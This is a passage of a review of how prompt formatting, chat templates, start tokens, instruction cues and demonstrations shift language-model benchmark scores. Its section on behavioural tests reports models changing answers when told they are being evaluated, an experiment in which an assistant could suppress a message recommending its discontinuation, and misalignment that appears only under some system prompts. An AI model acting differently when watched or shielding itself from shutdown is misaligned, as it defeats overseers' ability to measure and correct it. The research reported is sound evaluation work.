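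In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute Qwen's high scores instead to test questions that had leaked into its training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math 7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. The model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's exact completion rate was 0.0%.

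Leakage could also explain the effect of the template. A web page with a problem and its solution contains no role markers, so a question without the template resembles the page more closely and may make the model more likely to produce the memorised solution. Both explanations could be true, because a leaked problem followed by its solution is itself a joined question and answer.

Minerva Math provides some evidence that verbatim leakage is not the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of memorisation on it, with an exact completion rate of 0.37%, or one problem in 272. In Liu and colleagues' table, the 7B model solved about 58 of the problems without a template and 27 with Qwen's template. Memorised test questions could not easily produce that difference, but training on joined text in general could. However, the 1.5B model gained only about seven problems, and the completion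 test can miss problems that leaked in different words.

Later Qwen models show similar signs of leakage. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen3 14B Base still correctly answered 58.2% of the problems from MATH-500, but none from AIME 2025. AIME is much harder, which explains part of the drop. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports that Qwen3 8B became better at completing problems as it received more of their text, and treats this as evidence of memorisation.

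### How the baseline template changes a claimed training gain

Suppose a research group trains the 1.5B model with reinforcement learning, and the trained model averages 40% on the five benchmarks. The measured gain is 32.1 points if the group scored the untrained model with the R1 template, 15.8 points if it used the Qwen template, and 6.9 points if it used no template.

The largest figure combines two quantities:

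reported gain = (trained score − best untrained score) + (best untrained score − untrained score with the chosen template)

32.1 = 6.9 + 25.2

Changing the prompt would have gained the 25.2 points without any training. If the template is unsuitable, reinforcement learning may first have to undo the damage from the prompt, and the rising score during training can be mistaken for improved reasoning.

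This problem remains even when a model gets the same prompt before and after training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives base models the same prompts as their trained counterparts "to ensure a fair comparison". This shows what training changed under that prompt, which is useful to anyone who has to use it. But training used the same prompt, so some of the difference in scores may come from the trained model's familiarity with the template.

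Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, scored the base model Qwen2.5 32B without a template because this clearly worked better than the alternatives, and used each trained model's own template. Two of the three models trained with reinforcement learning still showed large gains. On AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs, the base model scored 8.3%, SimpleRL-Zoo 10.2%, DAPO 32.9% and Open-Reasoner-Zero 33.3%. On MATH-500, which has easier problems, DAPO scored 68.0%, below the base model's 70.1%. Hu and colleagues suggest that DAPO's training, which required integer answers, may have lowered that score.

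The choice of baseline also made little difference to the gain from Liu and colleagues' own training. Their trained 7B model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems. The untrained model solved five with the Qwen template and six without a template, so the gain was eight or seven problems.

Other published gains are more doubtful. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the models before this training than official releases or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the official or standardised result for the original model. The researchers mention prompt format as one possible cause of the low starting scores, along with answer extraction, sampling temperature, output limits and missing demonstrations.

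One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math 7B improved even when the training rewarded random answers. A reader commenting on the forum version of Chandak and colleagues' post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, gives the paper's starting score on MATH-500 as 49%. The standardised evaluation that Chandak and colleagues relied on had measured 64.3%, which is 15.3 points higher. The table shows the gains they list for the paper and what remains after subtracting those 15.3 points.

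| Reward during training | Reported gain (points) | Gain over the 64.3% baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Majority vote of the model's own answers | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 1.1 |

With the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards is less than half the gain from correct ones, compared with about three quarters with the lower baseline. Rewarding only the answer format added 16.4 points, close to the 15.3-point difference between the baselines, so the untrained model may have lost most of those 15.3 points because of how it formatted its answers. The lower baseline of 49% is also close to the 50.6% that Liu and colleagues measured with the Qwen template. These similarities don't prove that the template caused the low baseline.

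The right-hand column is also questionable, because it compares an untrained model under one setup with trained models under another. The forum reader objected that a better evaluation might raise every score by 15 points, including the trained models' scores, which would leave the gains unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should score all the models the same way, but they knew of no released weights for the trained ones.

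Wu and colleagues repeated the training, which partly answers the objection. Qwen2.5-Math 7B's apparent gains on MATH-500 mostly raised it to the score it had already achieved without a template before training, and they attribute these gains mostly to the model adapting to the template. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which cannot have leaked, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, still calls the cause of the gains from random rewards an open question, partly because the competing studies used different prompts and models.

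Errors can also inflate the trained model's score. Tu and colleagues reran seven trained models with a shared family of prompts, the same answer checker and 32 samples per question. In eight of 14 comparisons, the published score was higher than theirs. The largest difference was for Open-RS3 1.5B on AIME 2024, which had a published score of 46.7% but scored 30.9% in their rerun. They say that changes in templates and dataset versions move scores by several points, but their comparison does not isolate the template. The differences also reflect sampling settings and noise, which they estimate at three to five points on AIME.

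### Instruction-tuned models without their template

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) found that all six instruction-tuned models they tested scored lower with their chat templates than without them. They ran this test while choosing a prompt for *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, which mainly studies what happens when a model skips or repeats some of its layers. The result seems to contradict the common advice, which is always to apply an instruction-tuned model's own template because the model learned to answer in that layout.

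The wording of the prompt stayed the same across runs. It contained an instruction to give only a boxed final answer, one demonstration ("What is 1+1?") and the test question, and it ended with "Answer:". Each model received 200 mathematics questions, with greedy decoding, thinking mode off and a limit of 50 tokens per reply. For the Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 models, the runs with templates also added a system message, so the markers were not the only difference.

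The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two columns come from a larger comparison in the same paper, which used 10,000 questions. In that comparison, the version with a template put the demonstration into its own user and assistant turns.

| Model | Same wording, no template | Same wording, template | Larger test, no template | Larger test, demonstration in chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
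| Qwen1.5 MoE A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

The test has 200 questions, so Qwen3 8B's half-point loss is one question and Qwen2.5 3B's loss is four questions. For these two models, the test shows no clear effect. The drops for Qwen3 32B, Llama and Qwen1.5 are far too large to be noise.

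The larger comparison suggests that much of the drop in scores came from combining the template with a prompt designed for plain text. When the demonstration was formatted as chat turns, the template lowered Llama's score by 0.4 points instead of 18.0, and Qwen3 32B scored 16.6 points higher with the template than without it. The chat-turn version also used a different instruction and different grading software, so the layout may not account for the whole change.

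The 50-token limit probably explains much of Qwen3 32B's fall to 1.0%, since it can cut off a reply before the answer. Even without a template, 38.6% of the model's replies in the larger test contained no boxed answer. When Westerhoff and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, still without a template, the model's accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 5.6% to 37.0%.

These results show that the advice does not always hold. If a test requires an immediate short answer, a prompt that ends in "Answer:" can work better as plain text than inside a user turn. The results do not show that templates lower accuracy when models can reason before answering. The newest models in the experiment, from the Qwen3 family, date from 2025. Providers of commercial models normally apply the template on their own servers, so outsiders cannot run the same comparison on those models.

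### The start token

A start-of-text token carries no information about the question, but it can affect how a model processes the prompt. At each token, an attention head combines information from that token and the ones before it, using weights that add up to one. Models often place much of this weight on the first position, a pattern known as an attention sink. The first position can absorb weight that would otherwise go to irrelevant words.

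In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or repeated the start token in Llama and Mistral models, which normally use one. They measured loss on 1,024 short texts. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower loss means better predictions.

| Model | One start token | No start token | Two start tokens | Eight start tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
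| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.66 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 2.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.22 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 3.92 |

Omitting the start token raised Llama 3.1 8B's loss by 0.13, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 12%. Doubling the token lowered that probability by only about 2%. Mistral 7B did slightly better without the token, with a loss of 2.39 instead of 2.44.

Attention patterns inside the models help explain the difference. Peng and colleagues measured the share of attention heads that placed more than 30% of their weight on the first position. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the start token reduced this share only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, it was 95.4% with the token and 95.3% to 95.4% without it, because the attention sink formed on whatever token came first. In Mistral, removing the token reduced the share across all layers from 87% to 2%.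 Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which stops later tokens from attending directly to the start of a long text.

The experiment measured loss on texts of at most 64 tokens, not benchmark accuracy, so these figures do not show how many points a model loses on a benchmark such as MMLU when a token is missing or doubled.

Models can also learn from scratch without a start token. Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1.4B parameters with and without one, on 20 billion and 100 billion tokens of text. After the longer training, the average over six benchmarks was 58.1% with the token and 58.2% without it. The largest difference on a single benchmark was 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge, or about 13 questions. After the shorter training, the averages were 51.2% and 51.4%, respectively, and scores on two benchmarks differed by two to three points in opposite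 directions.

Developers can therefore probably train a model with or without a start token. Llama and Mistral use one, while Qwen and Pythia do not. But each model in the pre-training comparison learned with its own convention, so the result does not mean that an evaluator can safely drop the token from a model trained with it. Dropping it made Llama 3.1 8B's predictions measurably worse.

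## Instruction cues

An instruction cue is a phrase in the prompt that directs the model to do something, such as "Think step by step" or "End with the letter of the correct option". A model can fail to follow a cue, whereas special tokens and separators give it no instruction to follow. Cues also make the evaluator's requirements explicit, while a model has to infer them from demonstrations.

### What different cues ask for

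| What the cue does | Example | Does changing it change the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reasoning | "Let's think step by step." | The correct answer stays the same, but the model may do more work before answering |
| Fixes the form of the answer | "The last line must be: The answer is" and a number | The question stays the same, but the model has another requirement to meet |
| Sets effort or style | "Use three steps or fewer" or "Write a humorous answer" | Only if the score covers length or style |
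| Bears on the measured behaviour | "You are tested for alignment with human values" | Often, because the cue can change which response is appropriate |

A mathematics problem has the same solution whatever the cue, so differences in accuracy reflect how well the model finds that solution with each cue. Many tests of behaviour have no correct answer. If a test measures how often a model refuses requests, adding a sentence about caution to the prompt may change the behaviour being measured.

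A cue can also have two effects at once. The phrase that Qwen3's developers supply for cutting the model's reasoning short mentions limited time, so using it to study shorter reasoning also adds time pressure. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) therefore includes a control that ends the reasoning without the phrase.

### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known cue, "Let's think step by step", dates from 2022, when models often answered mathematics problems immediately. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put it at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. They then added an answer cue, such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the final answer from what followed. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems.

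They also tried 15 other phrases on MultiArith:

| Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7 |
| No phrase | 17.7 |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 13.1 |

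Only phrases that encouraged reasoning helped, but even among those nine the spread was 33 points.

The gain from reasoning could also depend on the answer cue. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the reasoning phrase raised the model's score from 12.7% to 54.8% when the answer cue matched the question type, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% when the cue was "The answer is". A score of 12.7% is far below chance for yes-or-no questions, so many of those replies probably contained no answer that the software could read. On MultiArith, the gain was above 56 points with either cue.

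Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, found that models could do well with instructions that made no sense. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Proper templates asked exactly that, misleading templates asked a different question, such as whether the text was sports news, and irrelevant templates inserted an unrelated remark about cooking stock. Given labelled examples, every model learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from proper ones. Results for misleading templates varied, but each model did significantly better with proper templates than with at least one of the two groups of misleading ones.

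The cues served different purposes in the two papers, which could explain why the papers seem to disagree about whether the meaning of an instruction matters. Webson and Pavlick's models received up to 256 labelled examples, and most were fine-tuned on them, so they could learn the task without the instruction. In the experiment by Kojima and colleagues, only the phrase made the model write out its reasoning. Without examples, most of Webson and Pavlick's models barely beat chance. T0++, which had the broadest instruction tuning, was the only one whose accuracy differed significantly between all template types.

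### Models that reason without being asked

By 2024, many models wrote out their reasoning without a cue. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2024 models on GSM8K, first with the questions alone and then with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the reply. The cue raised accuracy from 83.8% to 86.1% for Mathstral 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and from 88.6% to 90.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy rose much more for Llama 3.1 8B, from 67.3% to 81.4%. In one example from the paper, Llama states a wrong answer and then writes reasoning that leads to it, while Mathstral writes its reasoning first.

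*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) also found limited gains. Across all models combined, reasoning prompts raised accuracy by at most 2.78 points on any benchmark, which was not significant. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 100 papers found that the benefit depends on the task and is clearest for symbolic problems with several steps. The benefit also varied by task in the original results, where the phrase lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 64.6%.

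None of these experiments tested a model from 2026 that reasons by default. Evaluators can often control reasoning in such models through a setting instead of a phrase. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. That gain comes from extra computation, so it is not evidence of sensitivity to wording, but differences in effort settings can still distort comparisons between models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 use their highest effort setting by default, so testing them at their defaults against a model on a lower setting compares models doing different amounts of reasoning.

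Evaluators can also tell a model in words how much to reason. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes a test that asks each question with five different length instructions: a one-line answer, three steps of reasoning, seven steps, fifteen steps, and no limit. A model may not use the requested number of steps, so the length of its reply matters as well as the instruction.

### Which parts of a system prompt help

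A system prompt often combines several cues, so it is hard to tell which ones affect the score. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 short components, mostly written by a language model, in ten categories and combined them at random into 1,000 system prompts with up to 30 components each. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. The questions covered academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgement.

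A regression then estimated how each category related to average accuracy across the languages. The table shows the seven categories with statistically significant coefficients.

| Category | Example | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "Break the question into subquestions." | +0.026 |
| Emotion | "This is important to my career." | +0.021 |
| Scenario | "You will receive a $200 tip if you answer correctly." | +0.012 |
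| Role | "You are a mathematician." | −0.015 |
| Behaviour | "Ask follow-up questions before answering." | −0.021 |
| Style | "Write a humorous answer." | −0.047 |
| Cross-language | "Translate the question into multiple languages, then synthesize insights." | −0.122 |

These coefficients probably cannot be read directly as percentage points. The researchers seem to have rescaled their measures, because some coefficients for the variance in accuracy between languages are several times the average variance. The signs and relative sizes are still informative. Random assembly also kept reasoning cues from systematically appearing alongside other helpful components.

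After reading the models' outputs, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues concluded that role, style and behaviour components sometimes made a model follow the requested style at the expense of the task, which led to unnatural or off-topic reasoning. Some behaviour components also suit benchmarks poorly. If a model follows an instruction to ask a follow-up question, no user will reply and the scoring software will find no answer. Switching languages often distorted the meaning.

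The negative result for roles is slightly worse than that of Zheng and colleagues, who tested personas one at a time and found that most made no significant difference. A role may do more harm in a long prompt with other demands, but the regression did not test such combinations.

An automatic search for better prompts raised average accuracy from 52.1% to 62.1% for Qwen, from 37.6% to 41.6% for Llama and from 61.4% to 69.8% for Gemma. The lower figures are averages over random prompts, many of which contained components that lowered accuracy, so the gain over an empty system prompt could be much smaller. A prompt that works well for one model may not work well for another. The rank correlation of prompt scores was 0.70 between the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, but only 0.28 between the 1.5B and 7B versions.

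### Diffusion language models and the choice of template

Cues can also affect comparisons between methods run on the same model. A diffusion language model starts with a reply of only masked positions and fills them in over many steps. Its decoding method determines which positions to fill at each step. Filling one at a time is slow, so researchers have proposed methods that fill several at once, often reporting little or no loss of accuracy.

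In *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested such claims on LLaDA 8B with eight nearly identical templates for GSM8K. All asked for a step-by-step solution and a final line in a fixed form, but some began with a stray quotation mark, a dollar sign, "please" or "let's".

| Tokens filled at each step | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
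|---|---|---|---|
| The most confident one | 77.1 | 78.2 | 1.1 |
| All above 90% confidence | 77.0 | 78.3 | 1.4 |
| All above 80% confidence | 76.2 | 77.6 | 1.4 |
| The two most confident | 72.2 | 75.4 | 3.2 |
| The four most confident | 64.4 | 68.2 | 3.8 |

The small spreads are close to the technical noise. Running the same template on a different type of graphics processor changed single-token decoding accuracy by up to 0.8 points. The larger spreads fit the researchers' explanation that tokens chosen at the same time can conflict, which makes the output less stable.

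The 90% method beat single-token decoding with three templates, lost with four and tied with one. The gap was never more than about four questions out of 1,319, so a test with only one template could have put either method ahead, even though the two were practically equal. Filling four tokens at once, by contrast, lowered the score by 10 to 13 points with every template.

Rankings changed more when the templates were more varied. Zhang, Ren and colleagues ranked seven decoding methods under six GSM8K templates and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average tau was 0.539 for LLaDA 8B and 0.495 for LLaDA 1.5. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.539 means two templates ordered about five of the 21 pairs of methods differently. The templates also differed in their number of demonstrations, so cues did not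 cause all the disagreement.

In another experiment, prompt wording affected the score more than decoding speed did. A template that began "Hey, can you help me solve this math problem?" scored 68.2% with single-token decoding, which took 128 steps. One that asked the model to show its work and warned it to end with the answer line scored 74.0% with a faster method that took 25 steps. The researchers call these templates semantically equivalent, but the second has a much stronger instruction about answer format. Replies were also limited to 128 tokens, so a conversational template may have lost points because the model reached the limit before finishing.

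The effect of a reasoning phrase depended on the limit on reply length. When the template asked for reasoning, accuracy rose as the researchers allowed longer replies, and levelled off beyond 512 tokens. Without a reasoning phrase, accuracy fell once the limit exceeded 128 tokens, because the model tended to skip the reasoning and answer directly. An evaluator who tested only one limit could misjudge how much the phrase helps.

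### When the test measures behaviour

In mid-2026, a research team studied whether rewording prompts changes the results of behavioural tests. They used GPT-4o mini to create 26 variations of prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The variations ranged from typos and formatting to changes in tone and framing. The team ran them on fourteen models and used other language models to judge the replies.

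Most variations had no consistent effect across models or tests, and more capable models were not generally more stable. On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence for this effect was weaker on the other two tests.

The samples were too small to measure effect sizes precisely. The honesty and persuasion tests each used two base prompts, with 20 repeats of the original and four of each variation, so a model's rate under one variation came from eight replies. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 18 points, and a variation would have to move the rate by nearly 40 points to be distinguishable from the original.

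One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently increased sycophancy scores. The increase was larger for less capable models, although a few older Llama models account for much of that trend. The higher scores may not mean that the models became more sycophantic, because going along with a premise can be the right response when a user asks a model to suppose it is true. With this cue, the score also measures willingness to accept a premise, not just the tendency to flatter.

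A larger experiment shows that adding one sentence to a prompt can change models' answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of five facts about the war, each set to low or high. Every model rated each scenario ten times with the plain prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added.

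The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, a drop of 13.4 points (95% interval 10.7 to 16.2). The rating fell for all 20 models, including by 5.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 26.8 to almost zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered. The table shows how far the rating moved when each fact changed from low to high, in standard deviations of a model's own ratings.

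| Fact | Plain prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

With the plain prompt, the probability of success had the largest effect for 17 models. With the added sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models, mainly because domestic support and the probability of success had smaller effects. The effect of civilian victims did not change significantly.

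Chupilkin concludes that models react to being evaluated. But the sentence also hints at the desired answer, and a model could follow that hint as it would any instruction. The experiment had no control sentence, such as one announcing a test of something unrelated to values, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

Announcing a test seems to make some models refuse more often and others less often. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports an experiment with a sentence that described the task as an evaluation to be reviewed by safety researchers and mentioned a comparison with behaviour in deployment. With this sentence, a Claude Opus model refused less often and a Qwen3 model refused more often. The same experimenter also found that six models refused prompts from evaluations 7.5 to 13 points more often than prompts resembling ordinary use. The two sets of prompts differed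 in content, which may explain some of the gap. In a test of a dangerous capability, such extra refusals could lower the score of a model that can do the task.

Some cues address the measured behaviour directly. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces. In one workplace, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated how each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. Doubling the odds turns a rate of 1% into about 2%, and a rate of 33% into 50%.

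In these tests, telling the model to pursue a goal, to avoid actions that humans would disapprove of, or to act independently had some of the largest effects, while renaming the tag around the model's reasoning had a very small effect. The effects may differ in size in ordinary use, because the researchers had adjusted the workplaces until unsanctioned behaviour appeared, and some models' outputs included statements that they were being tested.

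Training can make behaviour depend on the prompt in less obvious ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models fine-tuned with a method meant to prevent misaligned answers. The models gave such answers in 2% of cases without a system prompt, but in 13% with some of the system prompts used to evaluate them. An evaluator who tested the models only without a system prompt would have missed the higher rate.

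## Demonstrations and their selection, order and placement

A demonstration is a solved example that shows the model what the evaluator wants, whereas an instruction cue states it. Demonstrations can show the form of the answer, such as a single letter after "Answer:", and can also teach the mapping from questions to answers. In the prompt about the Earth's core, the questions about plants and mammals show only the form, because they contain no information about the Earth. A prompt for sorting messages into a bank's own categories needs demonstrations to show both the form and the mapping, since a model cannot know in advance how the bank separates similar complaints.

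If a model fails without demonstrations because it answers in the wrong form, its score without demonstrations understates what it can do. Demonstrations can also raise the score of a model that does not know how inputs map to answers, because they give it information that the test question lacks.

### Demonstrations with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) separated the two jobs by giving models demonstrations with random labels. They tested six models from 2019 to 2021, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They scored each model with two methods and counted each pairing of model and method as a separate model, for a total of 12. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the question, while the channel method compares the probabilities of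 the question given each label.

Most models scored clearly higher with correctly labeled demonstrations than with no demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones preserved most of that gain, lowering scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

With only two labels, a random label is right half the time, so these demonstrations still contained some information about the mapping. Min and colleagues therefore also tested demonstrations whose labels were all wrong. On multiple choice, GPT-J kept 97% of the gain from demonstrations. In classification, its score dropped by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

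Other changes did more damage:

| Change to the demonstrations | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Random labels instead of correct ones | 0 to 5 points |
| Unrelated sentences instead of the task's own inputs | 3 to 16 points for most models tested |
| Random English words instead of the task's labels | 5 to 16 points with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |

In these models, demonstrations helped mainly by showing what the inputs and labels looked like. But many of the tasks were familiar, such as sentiment analysis, and a model that already recognises a positive review has little to learn about how inputs map to labels. Larger models can also learn a new input-label mapping from changed labels, according to a 2023 study that Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*.

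### Copying the demonstrated labels

Demonstrations also give the model answers to copy. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) studied this in GPT-3 with tasks such as SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. With four demonstrations, changing only their order moved the 2.7B model's accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

They traced the variation to three biases. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the demonstrations, labels that appeared near the end of them, and words that are common in general. When the demonstrations were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

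Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by replacing the test question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Let p be the vector of label probabilities for a real question, rescaled to sum to one, and p₀ the same vector for the empty input. The corrected scores are

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p₀)⁻¹ and b = 0

The softmax function does not change which label ranks first, so the rule amounts to dividing each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and picking the largest result. With one two-shot prompt, GPT-3 gave the empty input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. If a real review gets 58%, "positive" scores 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and "negative" scores 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to negative. With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

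Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. It resembles the earlier correction that subtracts an option's log-probability after a neutral prompt, but its neutral prompt includes the demonstrations and so captures the bias they create.

Copying becomes extreme when every demonstration has the same label. Liu (2026) tested this on six base models in *In-Context Fixation*. In the main task, the prompt gave a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and the model had to answer "dog" or "cat". Liu used eight demonstrations and measured how often the model preferred "dog" for descriptions of dogs.

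| Model | Accuracy with every demonstration labelled "cat" (%) | Accuracy with balanced labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0 | 56 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 86 |

Three of the models were near chance even with balanced labels, so Qwen3 8B provides the clearest evidence. It still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but got none right when all eight were.

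These results are consistent with those of Min and colleagues, because random labels usually leave both possible answers in the prompt. The models seemed to limit their answers to the labels shown in the demonstrations. When Liu replaced the labels with five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer.

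The models could still tell dogs from cats. Liu converted the activations in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B into next-word predictions, which favoured the right answer for nearly every question. The later layers then reversed this preference. In Pythia 1B, replacing the attention output of three layers with values from a matched prompt that had correct labels raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, almost the same as under the matched prompt itself.

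When all eight demonstrations are labeled "cat", the simplest rule that fits them is to always answer "cat", so a base model that continues the pattern is hardly malfunctioning. An evaluator can create this situation by accident. If two labels are equally common, four randomly drawn demonstrations will all share a label one time in eight. Calibration does not fully correct the problem, and it left a gap of 40 points in Liu's tests. Instruction-tuned models had gaps of 52 to 87 points with plain-text prompts. A chat template cut the gap to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but its effect varied between model families.

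### The order of the demonstrations

Four demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. On SST-2, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. In most of the failures, the model predicted one label far too often. Calibration raised accuracy considerably, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

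A demonstration order that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5B version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8B version. The rank correlation between the orders' scores with the 2.7B and 175B versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05, so using the same order for every model can still favor some models over others.

Lu and colleagues also proposed a way to choose an order without labelled data. The model generates a set of test inputs, then predicts their labels under each order. If a share p(v) of the predictions has label v, the entropy of the predictions is

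H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

and the method prefers orders with high entropy. An order that gives 95 positive and 5 negative predictions has an entropy of 0.20, while one that gives 55 and 45 has 0.69. On SST-2, this raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 1.5B from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method suits tasks in which the labels are about equally common. If 95% of the reviews really were positive, it would reject the orders that predicted this correctly.

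Order still matters in newer models, though less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined ten sets of demonstrations with ten orders each and measured the accuracy of GPT-5 nano and open models with up to 27B parameters on 500 test questions. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across sets in the same order. With a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about six points.

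Li and colleagues conclude that order can matter as much as the choice of examples, though their results support this better for classification than for mathematics. On GSM8K, the variation in scores was 1.4 points for order and 2.2 for selection. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to selection (2.0), but these figures include variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

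They also searched for good orders by testing 128 of them on separate development questions. In classification, the order chosen this way reached 99% of the accuracy of the best order on the test set. For generated answers it reached 95%, but order changed those scores so little that a randomly chosen order would often come about as close. The best order for GSM8K was no better than average on MATH, and vice versa.

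### Whether strong models still need worked examples

A demonstration for a math problem usually includes the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these worked examples still help. They used instruction-tuned models, mostly from 2024, including Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box.

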